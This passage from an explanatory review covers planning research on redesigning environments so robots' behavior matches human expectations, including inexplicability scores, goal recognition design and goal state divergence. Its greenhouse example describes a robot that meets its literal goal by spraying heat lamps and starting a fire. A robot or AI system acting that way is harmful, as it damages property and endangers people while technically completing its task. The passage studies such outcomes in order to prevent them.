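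It also changes what the 59 percent improvement means. Shortening any detour by one step lowers its score by 63 percent, whether the detour was two steps or twelve. If one long detour dominates the average, shortening it by one step would account for most of the reported fall. The figures after redesign imply that at least one task still had a detour of ten or more steps, which an observer would probably find about as odd as before. The average number of extra steps before and after redesign would have been easier to interpret.

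### Why longer use can favor no change

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested how the number of runs affects the choice of design. They took one Driverlog problem, allowed at most two modifications, and varied the weight on surprise ($\alpha$ = 0.5, 0.66, 0.75 or 1) and the number of runs (1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50). The program found worthwhile modifications even for a single run, but for 50 runs it chose none at any weight.

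An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a new rule removes a one-step detour from one of three equally likely tasks. The score for that task falls from 2.72 to 1, which lowers the average by 0.573. Introducing the rule adds 0.25 to the total, and the rule makes the robot's plan one action longer on every run, which adds another 0.25 each time. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the effects add up as follows:

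| Runs | Reduction in surprise | Added cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 10 | 3.73 | 2.75 | Yes |
| 20 | 5.03 | 5.25 | No |
| 50 | 5.70 | 12.75 | No |

The rule is worth introducing for up to 18 runs, although from the ninth run on it adds more cost per run than it saves in surprise.

The averages for the 20 Driverlog problems suggest a similar limit. The designs chosen for ten runs lower the average score by about 0.89 per run before discounting and add 1.26 actions to each plan. If those designs stayed in place longer, their benefit would run out after about 25 runs. In Blocksworld, where the reduction in surprise is much larger, the same calculation gives a limit of more than 500 runs. A change that restricts the robot can therefore be worthwhile over a long period if it removes enough surprise.

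Kulkarni and colleagues note that a designer who wants explicable behavior over longer horizons can raise $\alpha$. In the example above, the rule would be worthwhile over 50 runs only if $\alpha$ exceeded 2.24, which is more than twice the highest value they tried. But a higher $\alpha$ means that each surprise matters more, and a designer should have some reason to believe that before raising it. Raising it until the program recommends the preferred design would defeat the purpose of the calculation.

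### Simulated observers and rules they have to hear about

No people took part in these tests. The researchers wrote the false beliefs, chose modifications aimed at those beliefs, and measured surprise with a formula applied to the same mental models. The results are good evidence that the program can find modifications that lower the score, but they don't show whether a person would find the robot's behavior less strange. Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues had begun to address that question in earlier work by fitting a score to people's ratings.

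The benchmark modifications are also less physical than the restaurant's barriers. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that in all three domains, making the change may in practice involve telling people a rule, such as that the robot cannot move diagonally at certain places. Telling people such a rule is very close to explanation. When the search-and-rescue robot in *Expectation-Aware Planning* tells its commander that a passage is blocked, it removes an option from the commander's mental model, just as the grid modifications do.

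The formula counts the cost of a modification only once. This works for a barrier, or for a posted sign if people read it, but not for a notice that someone has to repeat to each new observer.

If someone has to notify the observers anyway, there may also be a better message. In Blocksworld, the modification makes the robot pick each block up from the table before stacking it, which lengthens its plans by almost 10 percent. The designer could instead tell people that the robot can hold only one block at a time. This is already true, and telling them would correct the belief that caused the surprise without lengthening the robot's plans.

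## Earlier environment design research and later extensions

Researchers had been studying how to influence agents by changing their surroundings for about a decade before the restaurant example. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) describes an interested party who wants to affect an agent's decisions but can make only limited changes to its environment. It traces the concept to a 2008 paper by Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes. The agents could be people. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, also by Zhang and Parkes, gives the examples of a teacher who wants to promote certain study habits and an online retailer who wants customers to write reviews.

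Kulkarni and colleagues adapted their design problem from the 2009 framework, but with a different aim. The retailer wants customers to act differently, whereas the restaurant's barriers change only what customers expect. Zhang, Chen and Parkes also covered the harder case in which the interested party only partly knows how the agent makes decisions, while the 2020 paper assumes that the designer knows both the robot model and the human mental model.

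### Making an agent's goal easy to recognize

Goal recognition design arranges an environment so that an observer can tell early what an agent is trying to do. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) introduced it in *Goal Recognition Design*, along with a measure called worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal plan before its goal must become clear. The goal stays hidden as long as the steps taken so far begin an optimal plan for at least two different goals, so a value of zero means that the first step reveals the goal.

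Their example is an airport with one entrance and two gates. A layout that fits their numbers has the gates four squares ahead of the entrance, one of them two squares to the left and the other two squares to the right. The shortest route to either gate takes six steps. A passenger can walk straight ahead for four steps and still be on a shortest route to either gate, so worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A barrier directly in front of the entrance makes the passenger step left or right at once, which lowers the measure to 0 without lengthening either trip.

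Keren and colleagues accepted only changes that left the shortest route to every goal as short as before. Among those that reduced the measure most, they chose the smallest change. Kulkarni and colleagues instead penalized longer plans, so a modification may lengthen the robot's plan if it makes the robot's behavior sufficiently less surprising.

To compute the measure for two goals, Keren and colleagues used a planning problem with two imaginary agents, each with its own copy of the facts and its own goal. The agents start together, and each step they take together counts as slightly less than two separate steps. A planner that minimizes the total therefore keeps them together for as long as it can without sending either on a detour, provided the reduction is too small to make up for the extra steps. In the airport, any reduction below one sixth of a step is small enough, because the agents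 can share at most six steps and the total reduction stays under one step.

An environment can make a robot behave as expected without making its goal clearer. In the illustrated restaurant layout, the robot reaches booth 2 by way of booth 1, so the five-move trip to booth 1 is also the start of the trip to booth 2. Counting moves alone, worst-case distinctiveness is 5 both before and after the owner installs the two barriers, even though both trips then have the best possible inexplicability score. More barriers would not help, because the robot has only one shortest route to each booth.

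### What the 2020 paper added

In goal recognition design, the observer understands what the agent can do but does not know its goal. In the restaurant example, customers may know where the food is going but misunderstand what the robot can do. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore added a second model to represent the observer's mistaken beliefs. They also added repeated tasks.

The agents in the 2014 paper always follow optimal plans, so any improvement has to come from the design. Kulkarni and colleagues' robot can accept a longer plan to meet expectations, which lets the designer leave some tasks as they are. Their main 2020 formulation depends on this willingness, but in their conclusion they describe two variants without it.

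In one extension, the robot follows only its own optimal plans, regardless of what people expect. The designer cannot count on it to choose the least surprising of these plans, so the design has to limit the worst inexplicability score among them. Suppose a booth is four moves from the kitchen through a swing door and six through the hall, and customers believe the robot cannot open the door. A cooperative robot takes the hall and makes two extra moves per trip. A robot that follows only its optimal plans uses the door and gets an infinite inexplicability score. The owner could lock the door, which sends the robot through the hall, or prop it open, which saves the two extra moves and leads customers to expect the short route too.

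This variant would probably need a different measure of distance. When every action has a cost of 1, the robot's optimal plans all have the same length, so they get the same score unless the observer thinks some of them are impossible.

In the other variant, the robot follows its optimal plan and explains itself, so the designer compares a one-time change to the environment with repeated explanations. Suppose the two barriers add 60 to the weighted total, as in the restaurant illustration, and each explanation adds 2. The barriers are then better only with more than 30 new customers. With a single regular who remembers the explanation, the robot has to give it only once, so explaining is always better. The choice therefore depends more on how often the customers change than on how often the robot makes the trip. Kulkarni and colleagues note that a full treatment would have to model how people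 update their beliefs after each explanation.

### Comparing outcomes instead of plans

Two of Kulkarni's 2020 coauthors later studied a different kind of mismatch. In *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026) compare the state in which a robot leaves the world with the state a person expected. They posted an earlier version, *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, in 2024. Sikes's 2025 master's thesis, which has the same title as the 2026 paper, describes the method at length.

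Their example is a greenhouse where someone asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps. The person expects it to use a watering pail and does not know that it can use a hose. The robot takes the hose and sprays the lamps, which shatter and set the plants on fire, although it has achieved its stated goal of watering them. A designer could have prevented this by moving the pail closer, covering the lamps or removing the hose.

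Goal state divergence is the set of facts that are true in either the final state the person expects or the one the robot produces, but not in both. Suppose the person expects wet plants, intact lamps and the pail beside the plants, but the robot leaves wet plants, broken lamps and the pail on its shelf. Three facts differ: "the lamps are intact", "the pail is beside the plants" and "the pail is on the shelf". The misplaced pail therefore counts twice as much as the broken lamps. Sikes acknowledges that the method treats all facts alike and suggests that later work should separate harmless differences from dangerous ones.

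The designer often cannot calculate the divergence exactly, because many plans may achieve the goal and nobody knows which one the person has in mind. Sikes and colleagues therefore use two bounds. The upper bound, $GD^{\uparrow}$, is the largest number of differing facts that any pair of plans could produce, one from the robot's model and one from the person's. The lower bound, $GD^{\downarrow}$, is the smallest. An upper bound of zero guarantees that the final states match, while a lower bound of zero means only that they could.

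Sikes also writes the divergence as approximately equal to the upper bound minus the lower bound. This is misleading because that difference measures how precisely the designer knows the divergence, not how large it is. If both bounds are 4, for example, their difference is zero, but the final states differ in exactly four facts.

The upper bound can be very loose because it covers every plan that works, however wasteful. Moving the hose to a far corner would make the robot less likely to use it but would not lower the bound, since the robot could still fetch it. Only removing the hose or making it unreachable would rule out the plans that use it. Sikes and colleagues accept that this can lead to more extensive changes than necessary, and the thesis has an appendix on restricting the bounds to more plausible plans.

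They compute the bounds by combining the two models into one planning problem, again with two copies of the facts. The planner finds a plan in the person's model, then a separate plan in the robot's model, and compares the two end states one fact at a time. A large penalty on every disagreement makes the planner search for the most similar end states, which gives the lower bound. Putting the penalty on agreements gives the upper bound. The 2020 method instead requires a single plan that works in both models.

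The design problem is then to find the cheapest set of modifications $\xi$ that brings both bounds within chosen limits:

$$\min_{\xi}\; C(\xi) \quad \text{such that} \quad GD^{\downarrow}(\xi) \le \ell \;\text{ and }\; GD^{\uparrow}(\xi) \le u$$

This avoids the weights that Kulkarni and colleagues needed to add surprise and furniture prices together. It also leaves out the robot's plan cost, so a modification that doubled the watering time would look as good as one that did not slow the robot down.

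The search first allows one modification. The planner finds a set of changes that brings the lower bound to zero, and the program checks whether the upper bound is also within its limit. If it isn't, the program excludes that set and the planner looks for another. When no sets remain, the program allows one more modification. Every modification in this version adds or removes one fact in a starting state and counts equally, so the first set that passes also has the fewest modifications.

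Sikes and colleagues tested the search on five standard planning domains. They took five problems from each and made five versions of every problem by deleting five random facts from the person's starting state, for 125 test problems in all. Averaging their reported times over the five problems in each domain gives:

| Domain | Planner chooses the changes | Program tries every set | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
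| Blocksworld | 94.7 s | 415.5 s | 4.4× |
| Depot | 75.7 s | 396.4 s | 5.2× |
| Elevator | 4.0 s | 19.4 s | 4.8× |
| Logistics | 31.7 s | 48.9 s | 1.5× |
| Zenotravel | 6.9 s | 30.2 s | 4.4× |

The gain is smallest in Logistics, probably because both methods have to check the upper bound, which takes about 27 of the 32 seconds there.

The thesis reports perfect alignment of the final states in every domain, but the way the researchers built the problems guaranteed that this was possible. Restoring the five deleted facts always removes the mismatch, and the researchers had rewritten the goals so that all plans would end in the same state. The experiments therefore avoid the difficulty with the hose, where a person and a robot who agree about everything can still choose plans that end differently. They give good evidence that the search is faster than trying every set, but only weak evidence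 about how much design would help in a real greenhouse.

Sikes and colleagues compare only the outcomes of the robot's plan and the expected plan, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues' 2020 paper compares the plans themselves. By the outcome measure, the restaurant robot's detour causes no divergence, because the food reaches the right booth either way. Conversely, if the person in the greenhouse knew about the hose, and watering with it took as many steps as watering with the pail, the 2020 distance would give the hose plan a perfect score of 1 even though the lamps would shatter. Sikes and colleagues note that a designer who cares about what happens along the way can add facts that record it, such as whether the lamps ever got wet.

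Saisubramanian and Zilberstein had already used environment design to limit unwanted outcomes. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), they proposed modest changes to the surroundings of robots already in use. They cited Amazon, which had covered warehouse skylights to reduce glare and turned air conditioning units to blow sideways. Sikes and colleagues object that the 2021 method relies on people to make the changes, whereas their own method selects changes using a model of what the person believes. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) instead aimed for a general method that could work with different measures and objectives.

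### When people do not take the shortest path

Goal recognition design uses optimal plans to predict what agents do, and the 2020 paper uses them to predict what observers expect. In *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents Using Machine Learning* (2025), Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, including Keren, replaced the optimal agent with a model learned from people's behavior. An earlier version, *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024), describes two experiments with paid online workers.

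In one experiment, 200 workers each played 15 navigation games on a six-by-six grid. The researchers trained a neural network on the moves of 160 workers and tested it on 20 others. It predicted 84 percent of the test group's moves, compared with 71 percent for a model that assumed people took the shortest path. Some of the difference may come from ties, since a person choosing between two equally short routes can take the one the shortest-path model didn't predict.

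In the other experiment, Kasumba and colleagues generated 30 grids and redesigned them in three ways, with up to 20 changes per grid. They randomly assigned each of 200 recruited workers to the original grids or one of the redesigned sets. The moves of people heading for different goals overlapped least on the grids redesigned by their optimization method with the learned model. A program given only the first part of each route also inferred the goals more accurately on these grids.

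In these experiments, a program observed people moving, so the results support learned models of how people act but do not show what people expect of a robot. A designer could learn those expectations with a similar method, by asking people to predict a robot's next move and training a model on their answers. This model would replace the assumption that every customer expects the shortest route.

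### What the designer owes the observer

A design can make people's expectations match a robot's behavior without making their beliefs accurate. The restaurant's customers see a closed gap and stop expecting the robot to use it, but they don't learn that it could not have fit through. If a waiter moves a barrier to clean the floor, customers will again expect the robot to use the gap and be surprised when it doesn't. Under the 2020 formula, a "wet floor" sign on a dry floor would also score as well as a real barrier if it changed expectations in the same way and cost the same.

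Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered addressed how to explain a designer's hidden intentions in a 2025 AAMAS paper. Customers might reasonably want to know why the barriers are there, and telling them would not make the barriers less effective.

The airport is a harder case. Keren and colleagues give security as a reason for tracking passengers, and Kasumba and colleagues warn that more accurate models of human behavior could support unethical surveillance. Airport passengers arguably have a stronger claim to an explanation than people in the restaurant, because the barrier is there to reveal something about them. But a passenger who knew the barrier's purpose could defeat it by stepping left and then walking around to the gate on the right.
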